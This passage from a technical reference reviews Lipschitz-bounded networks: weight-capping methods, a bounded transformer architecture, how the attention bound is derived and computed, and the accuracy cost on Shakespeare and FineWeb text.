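| Spectral hard cap | 5 | below the ceiling | within 1% |

Only spectral normalization and the two caps came within 1% of the baseline, and all three did so with a lower bound than weight decay. Their ceilings of 6 or 5 limit the bound to 216 or 125 respectively, while weight decay with λ = 0.1 allows a bound of up to 1,000. The same three methods made up the frontier at low loss. Projection to equal singular values kept exactly to its ceiling but reduced accuracy.

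The experiment doesn't establish an order among the top three. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of test images, before any variation between seeds. Newhouse and colleagues used all three in their transformer experiments. They left out additional weight decay there, although it might have helped, to isolate each constraint's effect.

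### The hammer's different record under each optimizer

The hammer falls behind Muon's updates because it resets only one singular value per step. Suppose 20 singular values sit at the ceiling and each rises by 0.01 at every step. The hammer resets each one only once every 20 steps, so after every reset the largest is still 0.19 above the ceiling. The excess is proportional to the learning rate, so it should shrink as the rate falls. This matches the MLP results, where the norm overshot its target and began to converge on it near the end of training. Newhouse and colleagues think the hammer might work with Muon in longer runs that also lower the learning rate to zero.

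Li examines a related method, which removes from each Muon update the part that would increase the weight matrix's top singular value. The other singular values can still grow until one overtakes the top one, and the method switches to that direction at the next step. Li considers this an advantage because training keeps changing the matrix in new directions. It is a drawback for enforcing a bound, because the method controls only one direction at a time while the other singular values can grow.

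The hammer handles AdamW's more concentrated updates better, and it gave the best results of the constraints tested with that optimizer. The bounds plotted for it are valid because they are calculated from the finished weights, regardless of how training produced them. But the hammer doesn't guarantee a bound before training, so a user who needs a bound of 10 has to train the network and then check whether it meets that bound.

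### Two image classifiers under attack

A lower Lipschitz bound should make a classifier harder to fool. Newhouse and colleagues tested this on two MLPs that each classified about 45% of images correctly. One, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The other, trained with Muon and a soft cap at 3, had a bound of 15.2, about 500 times lower. For both models, they added increasingly large disturbances, designed to cause mistakes, to 2,000 test images.

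The constrained network's accuracy fell more gradually than the AdamW network's, and fooling it took larger disturbances. The probability it gave to the correct class started lower but declined slowly, while the AdamW network's dropped sharply.

The accuracy curve is the stronger evidence of the two, because dividing a network's logits by a constant would make its probabilities lower and flatter without changing which class ranks first, with or without a disturbance. The constrained network kept more of its answers correct, so the training did more than shrink the logits.

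The bounds use RMS norms, while the attack budget is a Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the output has ten, so multiplying a bound by √(10/3,072), or about 0.057, converts it to Euclidean terms. The two bounds become roughly 0.87 and 435. If the top score leads the runner-up by 1, no disturbance shorter than about 0.58 can change the first network's answer. For the second network, the guarantee covers only disturbances shorter than about 0.001. Newhouse and colleagues did not report how many images had such a guarantee. They measured accuracy under an attack, which reveals only the failures that the attack finds.

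The pair also differs in both optimizer and constraint, so the test cannot separate their effects. Later work suggests that the optimizer matters even without a cap. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers in adversarial training, where a network learns from images that an attacker has altered. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 against two types of attack, reached 27.0% accuracy under the worst of three types with Muon, 12.0% with AdamW and 29.6% with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler method. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, accuracy was 16.2% with Muon, 2.5% with AdamW and 20.2% with stochastic gradient descent, though Yan and colleagues had little compute for tuning there. AdamW may thus be an unusually weak baseline for robustness, and Newhouse and colleagues did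 not include stochastic gradient descent in their sweeps.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that Muon had a similar advantage over Adam in image and language models when the test data differed from the training data in ways not designed to cause errors.

An accuracy of 45% is also low for CIFAR-10. One of the convolutional networks that Yan and colleagues trained with Muon correctly classified 83.2% of clean images, and 46.7% under an attack that could change every colour value by up to 8/255. It was more accurate under that attack than either MLP was without one. This robustness is only empirical, so a stronger attack could lower the 46.7%.

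### Transformers trained on Shakespeare

The best-known result from the small experiments is a transformer without layer norm that had a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of characters correctly. At an earlier stage of the same project, described in the master's-level *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, Newhouse (2025) needed a bound of 4 for the same accuracy. The lowest loss in the sweep was 1.20, from a transformer with a bound below 6.02. The two losses correspond to per-character perplexities of about 3.6 and 3.3.

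Reaching 1.29 required a weight ceiling of around 2. Setting every ceiling to 1 would have tightened the bound further but made the model's predictions worse.

Newhouse and colleagues compare their loss of 1.29 with the 1.47 that Andrej Karpathy published for nanoGPT, a small teaching implementation of GPT. Their constrained model was much smaller, with three blocks of width 256 instead of six of width 384, and it trained for 2,000 steps instead of 5,000. But Karpathy used AdamW, while Newhouse and colleagues used Muon and selected their model from a sweep of hundreds of runs. Karpathy's configuration was a quick example that trains in about three minutes on one GPU, and they acknowledge that it may not be carefully tuned.

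Size may not have helped Karpathy's model much either. sup computer's *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)* describes a rerun with about 10.7 million parameters that reached 1.46 and overfitted, learning details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. The dataset has only about a million characters. At 64 sequences of 256 characters per step, 5,000 steps are roughly 80 passes through it, and 2,000 steps are about 33. A smaller network with limited weights and a shorter run could do better here just because it overfits less. The comparison shows that a transformer with a small bound can model this text well, but not that the bound improved the result. The runs within the sweep are a better control because they share one architecture and include some with no weight decay.

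The project's data release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, contains the most accurate Shakespeare transformer and the two attacked MLPs. It describes the Shakespeare data as word-level, but the paper describes it as character-level. This matters because losses per word and per character are not comparable. The loss of 1.29 is plausible only for characters, since a per-word loss that low would be equivalent to choosing among fewer than four equally likely words at each position.

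The Shakespeare results also depended on a learning-rate change that Newhouse and colleagues could not explain. They halved the rate for each residual layer going back from the output. If they did this at each of the six residual connections, the first trained at 1/32 of the rate of the last. They could not reach their reported losses without this change. It may compensate for something in the constrained architecture, or it may only suit a small dataset. The sweep included no comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

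## Rebuilding the transformer and computing its bound

Capping every weight matrix bounds a ReLU MLP but not a transformer, because some of a transformer's other operations have no Lipschitz bound however small the weights are. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture as well as capping the weights. They took the new forms of attention and residual connection from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), in which Large, Liu and colleagues sought learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones.

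| Standard part | Problem | Replacement | Bound of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with scores qᵀk/√d | No bound over all inputs | Scores qᵀk/d, output multiplied by 1/3 | 1, if weights and activations have norm at most 1 |
| Residual connection x + block(x) | Bound of 2 even if the block has bound 1 | (1 − 1/n)x + (1/n)block(x), with n connections in the network | 1, if the block has bound 1 |
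| ReLU² in the MLP | Slope grows without limit | GELU/1.1289 | 1 |
| Layer norm | Extreme slope on nearly constant vectors | None | Not needed |
| Embeddings of any size | No limit on the inputs to attention | Embeddings with RMS norm at most 1 | Not needed |

### Why dot-product attention has no bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. To see why, suppose each token is a single number and every weight matrix equals 1. The output for token x is then a weighted average of all the tokens, where token y has weight proportional to e^(xy).

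With three tokens at 0, M and −M, the token at 0 weights all three equally, so its output is their mean, 0. If it moves slightly to the right, its weights shift towards M, faster when M is larger. The slope of its output at 0 is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, or 2M²/3 + 1/3. This is 1 for M = 1, 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. With M = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5.

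No single constant K works for every M, so attention has no Lipschitz bound. The general proof works the same way. When one token is zero, the slope of its output includes the variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues also show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not give attention a bound.

L2 attention scores a query and a key by the squared distance between them instead of their dot product. It has a Lipschitz bound over all inputs, but only if queries and keys share one weight matrix, and Qi and colleagues note that sharing the matrix makes the model less accurate.

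Ordinary dot-product attention also has a Lipschitz bound if its inputs are limited to a bounded region, but Kim and colleagues considered it a drawback that this bound depends on the region's size. Newhouse and colleagues accepted that drawback, kept dot-product attention, and calculated how large the inputs to each layer could become.

### Smaller attention scores

The √d in the usual attention score, qᵀk/√d, comes from treating q and k as random vectors of dimension d. If their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d, so dividing by √d gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.

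Trained queries and keys can align much more closely than random ones. If a query and a key of dimension d both have RMS norm 1 and point in the same direction, their dot product is d. For d = 128, dividing by √d gives an attention score of 11.3, while dividing by d gives 1. Large and colleagues therefore divide by d, which keeps every score between −1 and 1 as long as queries and keys have RMS norm at most 1.

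Scores in that range also prevent attention from focusing sharply. If two scores differ by 2, softmax gives the higher one e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the lower one. Among 1,000 tokens, the highest-scoring token can therefore receive at most 0.7% of the total weight. Weight matrices with larger norms lift this restriction, since queries and keys of norm 8 allow scores up to 64. The restriction is probably one reason the models with the tightest bound were much less accurate.

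The attention output is multiplied by 1/3 because attention uses its input three times. If the query, key and value matrices all have norm 1, moving the input by δ can move the queries, keys and values by up to δ each, or 3δ in total. The factor of 1/3 brings the bound of the whole operation back to 1.

### The attention theorem

Large and colleagues proved that attention with 1/d scaling has bound 1 when its queries, keys and values have norm at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues needed to allow larger norms, so they extended the result. Write ‖·‖ for the max-token RMS norm, and let

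F(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ/d + M)v,

where the mask M prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The theorem states that small changes Δq, Δk and Δv move the output by at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

The proof starts from the matrix of attention weights, A = softmax(qkᵀ/d + M). The output is Av, so to first order it changes by A(Δv) + (ΔA)v. The rest of the argument bounds these two terms:

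1. Each row of A contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. A(Δv) is therefore an average of the changes in the values, and an average cannot be larger than the largest of them. Its norm is at most ‖Δv‖.
2. Differentiating the softmax gives ΔAᵢⱼ = (1/d) · Aᵢⱼ · [Δqᵢ · (kⱼ − k̄ᵢ) + qᵢ · (Δkⱼ − Δk̄ᵢ)]. Here k̄ᵢ is the average of the keys under token i's attention weights, and Δk̄ᵢ is the average of their changes under the same weights.
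3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product divided by d is at most the product of the two RMS norms. This step uses up the 1/d in the scores.
4. The average distance of the keys from their mean is at most their root-mean-square distance from it, which is at most the norm of the largest key. The same holds for the changes in the keys. The absolute values in each row of ΔA therefore sum to at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖.
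5. Multiplying by v gives (ΔA)v a norm of at most ‖v‖‖k‖‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖‖q‖‖Δk‖.

Adding the bounds from steps 1 and 5 gives ‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖‖k‖‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖‖q‖‖Δk‖. Replacing each coefficient with the largest of the three gives the theorem.

The theorem concerns small changes, but it extends to large ones. The straight line between any two inputs whose tokens have norm at most a stays within that limit, so the slope along it never exceeds the maximum for that region. The bound therefore holds for all inputs in the region, but not outside it.

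For a whole attention block, the bound also includes the four weight matrices:

B_attn = ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖).

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O is the output matrix that follows. If all four have norm σ and the input has norm a, then the queries, keys and values have norm at most σa, and the formula becomes σ² · max(1, σ²a²). Once σa exceeds 1, the bound is σ⁴a², so it grows with the square of the input's norm.

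The theorem's bound does not depend on sequence length, although Luo and colleagues describe attention's bound as growing with both the length and the size of the inputs. The difference comes from the norm. *How Smooth Is Attention?* shows that for inputs in a limited region, attention's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm can grow like √n for a sequence of n tokens. If every token attends almost entirely to one token, and that token's value moves by δ, then all n outputs move by about δ. The total change is about √n · δ in the Euclidean norm, but only about δ in the max-token norm.

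The proof covers a single attention head. Transformers usually split queries, keys and values among several heads, and one head's share of a vector can have a larger RMS norm than the whole vector, up to twice as large with the four heads used in the Shakespeare models. The theorem applies unchanged to multiple heads only if each head's part of the weight matrices also stays within the ceiling. The published formulas include no correction for the larger norm.

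### Residual connections as weighted averages

An ordinary residual connection, x + block(x), can double the bound even when the block has bound 1. This happens if the block copies its input.

Large and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average. With n residual connections in the network, each one outputs

((n − 1)/n) · x + (1/n) · block(x).

If the block has bound B, the connection has bound (n − 1)/n + B/n, which equals 1 when B = 1. A stack of any depth then has bound 1. Together, the n blocks can still have a substantial effect, since each contributes 1/n.

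The transformers with 145 million parameters have 24 residual connections, 12 around attention and 12 around MLPs. Each connection keeps 23/24 of its input and adds 1/24 of the block's output.

### The nonlinearity, the embeddings and layer norm

The speedrun baseline's MLPs use ReLU², which squares positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Like x², it has no Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues replaced it with GELU divided by 1.1289, GELU's steepest slope, so the result has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

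Large and colleagues multiply GELU by √2 to preserve the size of typical inputs, which have a balance of positive and negative entries and which GELU would otherwise shrink. Newhouse and colleagues instead divide GELU by its maximum slope, because a certificate has to cover the worst input.

They also kept the RMS norm of every token's embedding at or below 1 throughout training. This limits the size of the input to the first attention block for every possible text, and the calculation starts from that limit. The bound applies from the embeddings onwards because tokens are discrete and cannot change by small amounts.

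Layer norm divides by the standard deviation, so it can greatly enlarge small differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which enlarges the difference between them by a factor of 1,000. Smaller entries give larger factors. Qi and colleagues conclude that layer norm has no Lipschitz bound, whereas Kim and colleagues state that it has one. The disagreement probably comes from a small constant that most implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This constant makes the largest possible factor finite, but a typical value of 10⁻⁵ still allows a factor of about 316 at every layer norm.

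Large and colleagues kept layer norm, which gave them the activations of norm 1 that their result for attention requires. They initialized the weights to meet their conditions but did not enforce those conditions afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer norm and enforced the weight norms instead. Without layer norm, nothing resets the size of the activations between blocks, so their maximum possible size has to be tracked through the whole network.

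They removed QK norm too, which has a similar problem with vectors close to zero. They left out logit softcapping to test whether the model could train without any of the usual stabilizers. Softcapping would not have affected the certificate, because the slope of c · tanh(z/c) never exceeds 1. They also removed the speedrun's extra skip connections between distant layers and its learnable scale parameters.

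### How LipsFormer differs

In LipsFormer, Qi and colleagues solve the same problems with different parts. They replace layer norm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean from a vector but does not divide by the standard deviation. For vectors of dimension D, CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant at the start of training is D/(D − 1), which is close to 1. Each residual connection outputs x + αf(x), where α is a set of learnable weights that start small.

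LipsFormer's attention scores use cosine similarity. It rescales every query, key and value w to

w/√(‖w‖² + ε),

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length and ε is a small positive constant. The rescaled vectors have length below 1 however large the input is, so this attention has a bound over all inputs. In tests on the ImageNet image collection, LipsFormer reached 81.6% accuracy with cosine attention and 81.3% with L2 attention. With ordinary dot-product attention, training diverged.

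The bound requires ε to be greater than 0. If ε = 0, normalization turns w and −w into opposite vectors of length 1, however short w is, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the output by 2. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope is at most 1/√ε = 1,000. Every term in Qi and colleagues' bound for attention contains the factor 1/√ε, so their theorem gives no finite bound at ε = 0. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0.

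Qi and colleagues also prove a bound for the whole network. If every block has a bound of at most κ and α = 1/n, the n residual connections together have a bound of (1 + κ/n)ⁿ, which is less than e^κ. For κ = 1 and n = 24 this is 2.66, while the weighted average gives exactly 1. With either formula, the bound does not grow exponentially with depth as long as κ stays fixed.

However, κ can grow during LipsFormer's training, because Qi and colleagues set the matrices' spectral norms to 1 only at the start. They also let α grow, although they note that one could constrain it. When Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version of LipsFormer on web text, α started at about 0.04. By the end, its largest entries were typically around 0.5 in the attention connections and 0.15 in the MLP connections.

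Setting ε to 10⁻⁶ in this version made a finite bound possible, and the bound calculated from the trained weights was about 10^129. The factor of 1,000 from ε in each of 12 attention blocks accounts for 36 of those 129 orders of magnitude.

The correct figure from this formula may be much larger. It includes a factor of N(N − 1), where Qi and colleagues define N as the number of tokens in the sequence, but Newhouse and colleagues used 128, the dimension of an attention head. A sequence of 1,024 tokens would make the leading term about 64 times larger in each attention block, which adds nearly 22 orders of magnitude over 12 blocks.

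*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) changes attention further by writing each attention layer as a small step downhill on a convex function. If the step is short enough and the other tokens stay fixed, the layer has bound 1 with respect to the token being processed. A separate bound for changes to the other tokens depends on the network's depth and on the region the inputs come from. The longest allowed step depends on the size of the layer's inputs, so this design also requires tracking activations from layer to layer. Furuya and colleagues prove that, on a limited region, such networks can approximate any function that has the corresponding bounds.

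### Computing the bound in two passes

The Lipschitz bound for attention depends on the size of its inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues go through the network twice. They first calculate how large the activations can become, then use those limits to bound the network's sensitivity. Both passes use only the norms of the weight matrices and need no input text.

In the activation pass, a is the largest possible norm of any token's vector. It starts at 1, the limit on the embeddings, and changes at every residual connection:

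- **Attention:** a becomes (23/24)a + (1/24) · ‖W_O‖‖W_V‖a/3. Attention averages the values, so the average is never larger than the largest value.
- **MLP:** a becomes (23/24)a + (1/24) · ‖W_out‖‖W_in‖a/1.1289, where W_in and W_out are the MLP's two matrices. GELU never increases the size of a number, so GELU/1.1289 shrinks every number by at least a factor of 1.1289.

In the sensitivity pass, L is the Lipschitz bound of the network up to a given point. It also starts at 1. At a residual connection around a block with bound B, L becomes

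(23/24)L + (1/24)LB.

For attention, B is B_attn from the theorem, computed with the activation limit at that point. For an MLP, B is the product of the two matrix norms. After the last connection, L is multiplied by the norm of the output matrix and by the final logit scale, a constant that multiplies the logits.

This method gives a tighter bound than LipsFormer's e^κ because it uses each matrix's own norm instead of applying the largest block bound to every block.

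The published activation formula for attention omits the factor of 1/3 that is included in the block's output. Including it is valid and gives a smaller bound. The estimates below suggest that the reported bounds were calculated with it.

### An extra division in the MLP's bound

The published formula for an MLP's sensitivity is ‖W_out‖‖W_in‖/1.1289, but the division appears to be a mistake. GELU has a maximum slope of 1.1289, so GELU/1.1289 has a maximum slope of 1, and the MLP's bound is ‖W_out‖‖W_in‖. Dividing again would count the rescaling twice. The division does belong in the activation pass, where it follows from the size of GELU's output rather than its slope.

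Correcting the formula has little effect on the total bound. Each of the 12 MLPs can change the bound by at most a factor of 1.1289, so together they can change it by at most 1.1289¹², or about 4.3. The correction raises the bound by about 6% when every matrix has norm 1, by a factor of 2.9 when every matrix has norm 8, and by a factor of 3.8 when every matrix has norm 16. A factor of 4 hardly matters for a bound with more than a hundred digits, but a certificate should still be corrected because it is supposed to hold without exception.

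### Estimates for different weight ceilings

Both passes can be calculated by hand if every weight matrix is exactly at its ceiling. The estimates in this table were calculated for this reference and are not published results. To stay close to the reported calculation, they include the factor of 1/3 in the activation pass and keep the extra division by 1.1289. The reported bounds are for models trained with spectral normalization.

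| Weight ceiling | Largest possible activation norm after the last block | Estimated bound | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1 | about 8 | under 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10^7 | |
| 4 | 1,400 | 10^49 | |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10^9 | 10^137 | 10^134 |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10^274 | 10^264 |

At ceiling 1, every block has bound 1, so the residual connections together also have bound 1. The model's final logit scale of 8 makes the total bound 8, which the extra division would lower to 7.6. Spectral normalization overshoots by about 10%, so every matrix inside the blocks could have norm 1.1. That would raise the total to about 9.5, or to 10.4 if the output matrix had that norm too.

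At ceiling 8, the first attention block receives inputs of norm 1. Its queries, keys and values can have norms up to 8, so the theorem's factor is 64 and the block's bound is 8² × 64 = 4,096. The residual connection weights the block by 1/24, which raises L from 1 to about 172. The first MLP multiplies L by 3.3, to about 570.

By then, the activations can have norm up to 6.1. The second attention block's bound is therefore about 154,000, or 6.1² ≈ 38 times the first one's, and L rises to 3.7 million. Each further pair of blocks multiplies the activation limit by 6.1. The twelfth attention block alone multiplies L by about 4 × 10^19.

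The estimates for ceilings 2 to 16 cover only the residual connections. Including the output matrix and the logit scale would raise the estimates at ceilings 8 and 16 by around two orders of magnitude, if the logit scale is again 8. Omitting the 1/3 in the activation pass, as the published formula does, would raise these two estimates to 10^176 and 10^328, much further from the reported bounds.

Bounds this large are extremely sensitive to the weight norms. The reported 10^134 would result if every matrix had norm 7.85 instead of 8, and the reported 10^264 if every matrix had norm 15.3 instead of 16. If every norm were 10% above the ceiling of 8, the bound would be 10^153, so the matrices in the reported model cannot all have exceeded the ceiling by that much if the calculation used their actual norms. At the same ceiling, the reported bounds were only 10^110 with the soft cap and 10^105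 with the hard cap, which correspond to typical norms of about 6.7 and 6.5. Both methods can push norms below the ceiling, and small gaps compound over 24 connections.

The gap between the ceiling and the actual norms can matter even more in a smaller network. The best-known Shakespeare transformer had a norm ceiling of around 2 and a reported bound below 2. With six residual connections and every norm at 2, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1,000, so many of its matrices must have stayed well below the ceiling. This is plausible because the output matrices of its blocks started at zero and its early layers trained at reduced learning rates.

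### Why depth matters only above ceiling 1

At ceiling 1, the bounds don't grow in either pass. The activations start with norm at most 1, and a weighted average of such vectors also has norm at most 1. Every attention block and MLP therefore has bound 1, so averaging leaves L unchanged, whether the model has 24 connections or 2,400.

When the ceiling is above 1, the weighted average still limits how much the total bound can grow with depth. If every block had the same bound B, n residual connections would have a total bound of (1 + (B − 1)/n)ⁿ, which never exceeds e^(B−1). A residual network made only of MLPs at ceiling 8 would have a bound of about 3 × 10^12 with 24 connections, and no more than about 10^24 at any depth.

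Attention removes this limit in practice, because its bound grows with the square of the activation norm, which can also grow from block to block. At ceiling 8, the first attention block adds 2.2 orders of magnitude to the bound, the second adds 3.8, and the twelfth adds 19.6. If the activations stayed at norm 1, the estimate would fall from 10^137 to about 10^33.

The bound therefore grows quickly with depth, even though each block has a smaller share in the average in a deeper network. With a ceiling of 8, the same calculation gives about 10^55 for 12 connections, 10^137 for 24 and 10^324 for 48.

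## What the bound costs in accuracy on web text

Newhouse and colleagues trained Lipschitz-bounded transformers with 145 million parameters on FineWeb, the web text used in the NanoGPT speedrun. Their model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the speedrun baseline. They matched the baseline only by increasing the weight ceiling to 16, which raised the bound to 10^264, and by training on four times as many tokens.

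### Changes to the speedrun recipe

To avoid comparing their method with a poorly tuned baseline, Newhouse and colleagues started from the speedrun record of early 2025, which contestants had already tuned for speed. That recipe reaches its target loss of 3.28 after 0.7 billion tokens, which takes about three minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

They kept the training data and its order, the validation text, the Muon optimizer and most of the training procedure. The main changes were the new attention, residual connections and nonlinearity, the removal of all normalization, and a cap on every weight matrix after each step. They also made some smaller changes:

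- Every weight matrix in the linear layers started out orthogonal, with all its singular values equal.
- They restored an attention layer that the speedrun had dropped, which gave the model its full 12.
- The speedrun multiplies each Muon update by √(d_out/d_in) or by 1, whichever is larger. They always used √(d_out/d_in), so that the size of each step matched the norm they were capping. For a matrix with four times as many inputs as outputs, this halves the update.

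### Results at each ceiling

The perplexities in this table are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Weight ceiling | Constraint | Lipschitz bound | Tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | none | 0.7B | 39.4% | 3.280 | 26.6 |
| Karpathy's baseline | none | none | none | 8.9B | not given | 3.280 | 26.6 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | none | 0.7B | 37.4% | 3.491 | 32.8 |
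| LipsFormer | none | none | 10^130 | 0.7B | 30.1% | 4.130 | 62.2 |
| Constrained | 1 | spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7B | 21.2% | 5.047 | 156 |
| Constrained | 8 | soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7B | 36.5% | 3.567 | 35.4 |
| Constrained | 8 | spectral normalization | 10^134 | 0.7B | 36.2% | 3.582 | 35.9 |
| Constrained | 8 | hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7B | 34.8% | 3.810 | 45.2 |
| Constrained | 16 | spectral normalization | 10^264 | 2.8B | 39.5% | 3.280 | 26.6 |
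| Same architecture, no caps | none | none | none | 0.7B | diverged | diverged | diverged |

With a bound of 10, the model's perplexity was nearly six times the baseline's. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 8 recovered most of the lost accuracy but increased the bound by more than 100 orders of magnitude. The table has no runs with ceilings between 1 and 8, where the bound would still be fairly small. A ceiling of 2 would give a bound of around 10^7, by the estimates in the previous section.

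At ceiling 8, the soft cap and spectral normalization differed by 0.015 in loss. Newhouse and colleagues report a "final loss variance" of 0.0008. If this is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.028 and the two methods are indistinguishable, but if they meant the standard deviation, the difference is real but small.

The hard cap's loss was 0.243 higher than the soft cap's. The hard cap's fixed approximation error is a more likely cause than tighter weights, because the two bounds correspond to nearly the same typical weight norm. The gap appeared only in this larger experiment, as the two caps had performed about equally well on small image classifiers.

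### The token cost of matching the baseline

The model with ceiling 16 needed 2.8 billion tokens to reach the loss that the speedrun baseline reached with 0.7 billion, or 4 times as many. Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, on which the speedrun builds, needed 8.9 billion, or 3.2 times as many as the constrained model. That saving comes from Muon and other improvements that the constrained model inherited from the speedrun, not from the weight caps. Without the caps, those improvements had cut the number of tokens by a factor of nearly 13.

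When both models were trained on 0.7 billion tokens, the best constrained model at ceiling 8 had a loss 0.287 above the baseline's, or a 33% higher perplexity. The equal-token gap at ceiling 16 is unknown because Newhouse and colleagues report no ceiling-16 run with 0.7 billion tokens and no baseline run with 2.8 billion.

Other experiments allow a rough estimate of the gap at equal training tokens. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues reported results for models of 360 million parameters at several training lengths. Doubling the training data from 14.4 to 28.8 billion tokens lowered the loss by 0.062, and later doublings helped less. If each of two doublings lowered the speedrun baseline's loss by a similar amount, that loss would be about 3.16 at 2.8 billion tokens. The ceiling-16 model's loss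 would then be about 0.12 higher at equal tokens, and its perplexity roughly 13% higher. The real gap could differ because Hu and Zhang's experiments used a different model and different data.

### Separating the causes

The constrained models differ from the speedrun baseline in their ceilings, their architecture and how thoroughly they were tuned, and they lack some of its features. Only some pairs of runs help separate the effects of these differences on accuracy.

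| Comparison | Increase in loss | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 1 against ceiling 8, both with spectral normalization | 1.465 | the ceiling, and possibly the logit scales |
| Hard cap against soft cap, both at ceiling 8 | 0.243 | the capping method |
| Modula baseline against speedrun baseline | 0.211 | probably the architecture and the missing speedrun features |
| Soft cap at ceiling 8 against Modula baseline | 0.076 | probably the caps and the missing normalization |
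| Ceiling 16 against speedrun baseline | 0 | all of these, plus four times the tokens |

The clearest result is that lowering the ceiling from 8 to 1 multiplied perplexity by more than four, but even in this comparison, other settings may have differed too. Newhouse and colleagues had no principled way to choose the ceiling, the final logit scale and the scale of the attention scores, so they chose them using sweeps. They report a final logit scale of 8 for the ceiling-1 model, and the other models may have used different values.

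A function with a Lipschitz bound of 10 could still predict text confidently and accurately. Suppose a model gives one token a logit 20 above all the others, which puts more than 99.9% of the probability on that token. Switching the prediction to another token changes only two of roughly 50,000 logits, so the logit vector moves by about 0.13 in RMS norm. A bound of 10 allows this if one token's embedding moves by at least about 0.013, and the embeddings of different tokens can be much farther apart than that.

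The loss of accuracy must come from how this network meets the bound. Because every matrix has norm 1 or less, attention cannot focus sharply on a few tokens, and no layer can amplify a small but important difference. A different architecture might be more accurate under the same bound.

**The architecture and the speedrun features.** The Modula baseline suggests that much of the gap at ceiling 8 has little to do with the weight caps. Newhouse and colleagues do not describe this run, but it probably used the new attention and residual connections without caps, because Modula is the software library built around Large and colleagues' architecture. It must also have kept some form of normalization, since the same architecture diverged without normalization or caps.

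If so, the architecture and the missing speedrun features account for 0.211 of the 0.287 gap between the soft-capped model and the speedrun baseline, or nearly three quarters. Their effects can't be separated. Contestants added extra skip connections and learnable scales because these sped up training, so removing them would probably hurt even an ordinary transformer.

The remaining 0.076 combines the effects of the caps and of removing normalization. An uncapped run without normalization would have separated the two effects, but that run diverged. A capped run with normalization would also have helped separate them, though normalization would have broken the Lipschitz bound.

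The speedrun baseline had been tuned in a public contest, while the constrained recipe came from one group's sweeps. This probably favoured the baseline, so more tuning of the constrained recipe may close some of the accuracy gap.

### The comparison with LipsFormer

The soft-capped model had a smaller Lipschitz bound than LipsFormer, 10^110 against 10^130, and a much lower loss. But the LipsFormer run differed in many other ways, including its attention, normalization and learning-rate schedule, so capping the weights may not have caused the improvement. LipsFormer also skipped each residual connection at random half the time during training to prevent overfitting. Overfitting is unlikely when a model sees 0.7 billion tokens only once, so the skipping may only have slowed learning.

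Newhouse and colleagues gave LipsFormer one advantage by training it with Muon. An exact replication with AdamW reached a loss of 4.86 and an accuracy of 22.7%. The Muon version's accuracy was 30.1%, but they report its loss as 4.130 in their main results and 3.61 where they describe the AdamW test. The higher figure is more plausible, since the hard-capped model had a loss of 3.810 with a higher accuracy of 34.8%.

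### Weight limits in models that keep normalization

Later experiments apply weight-norm limits to otherwise ordinary transformers, so they can test whether the limits themselves reduce accuracy. The closest in size and data is *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026), which trained a model of about 160 million parameters on 10.5 billion tokens of FineWeb. Muon without weight limits reached a perplexity of 22.49 at its best learning rate. Adding weight decay, which keeps the weight norms bounded, improved perplexity slightly, to about 22.0.

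Their explanation is that Muon's steps have a fixed length for a given learning rate, so each step changes the weights by a smaller proportion as they grow. If a matrix's norm grows in proportion to the number of steps, the relative change from an update at step 10,000 is a tenth of that at step 1,000. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because the weights then grow faster too. Multiplying the rate by 16 increased the total relative movement allowed over training by only about 15%.

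This benefit requires slow growth, not a strict ceiling. Glentis and colleagues propose an optimizer, also called MuonGS, that removes the part of each update pointing along the current weights:

Õ = O − (⟨W, O⟩/‖W‖²) · W.

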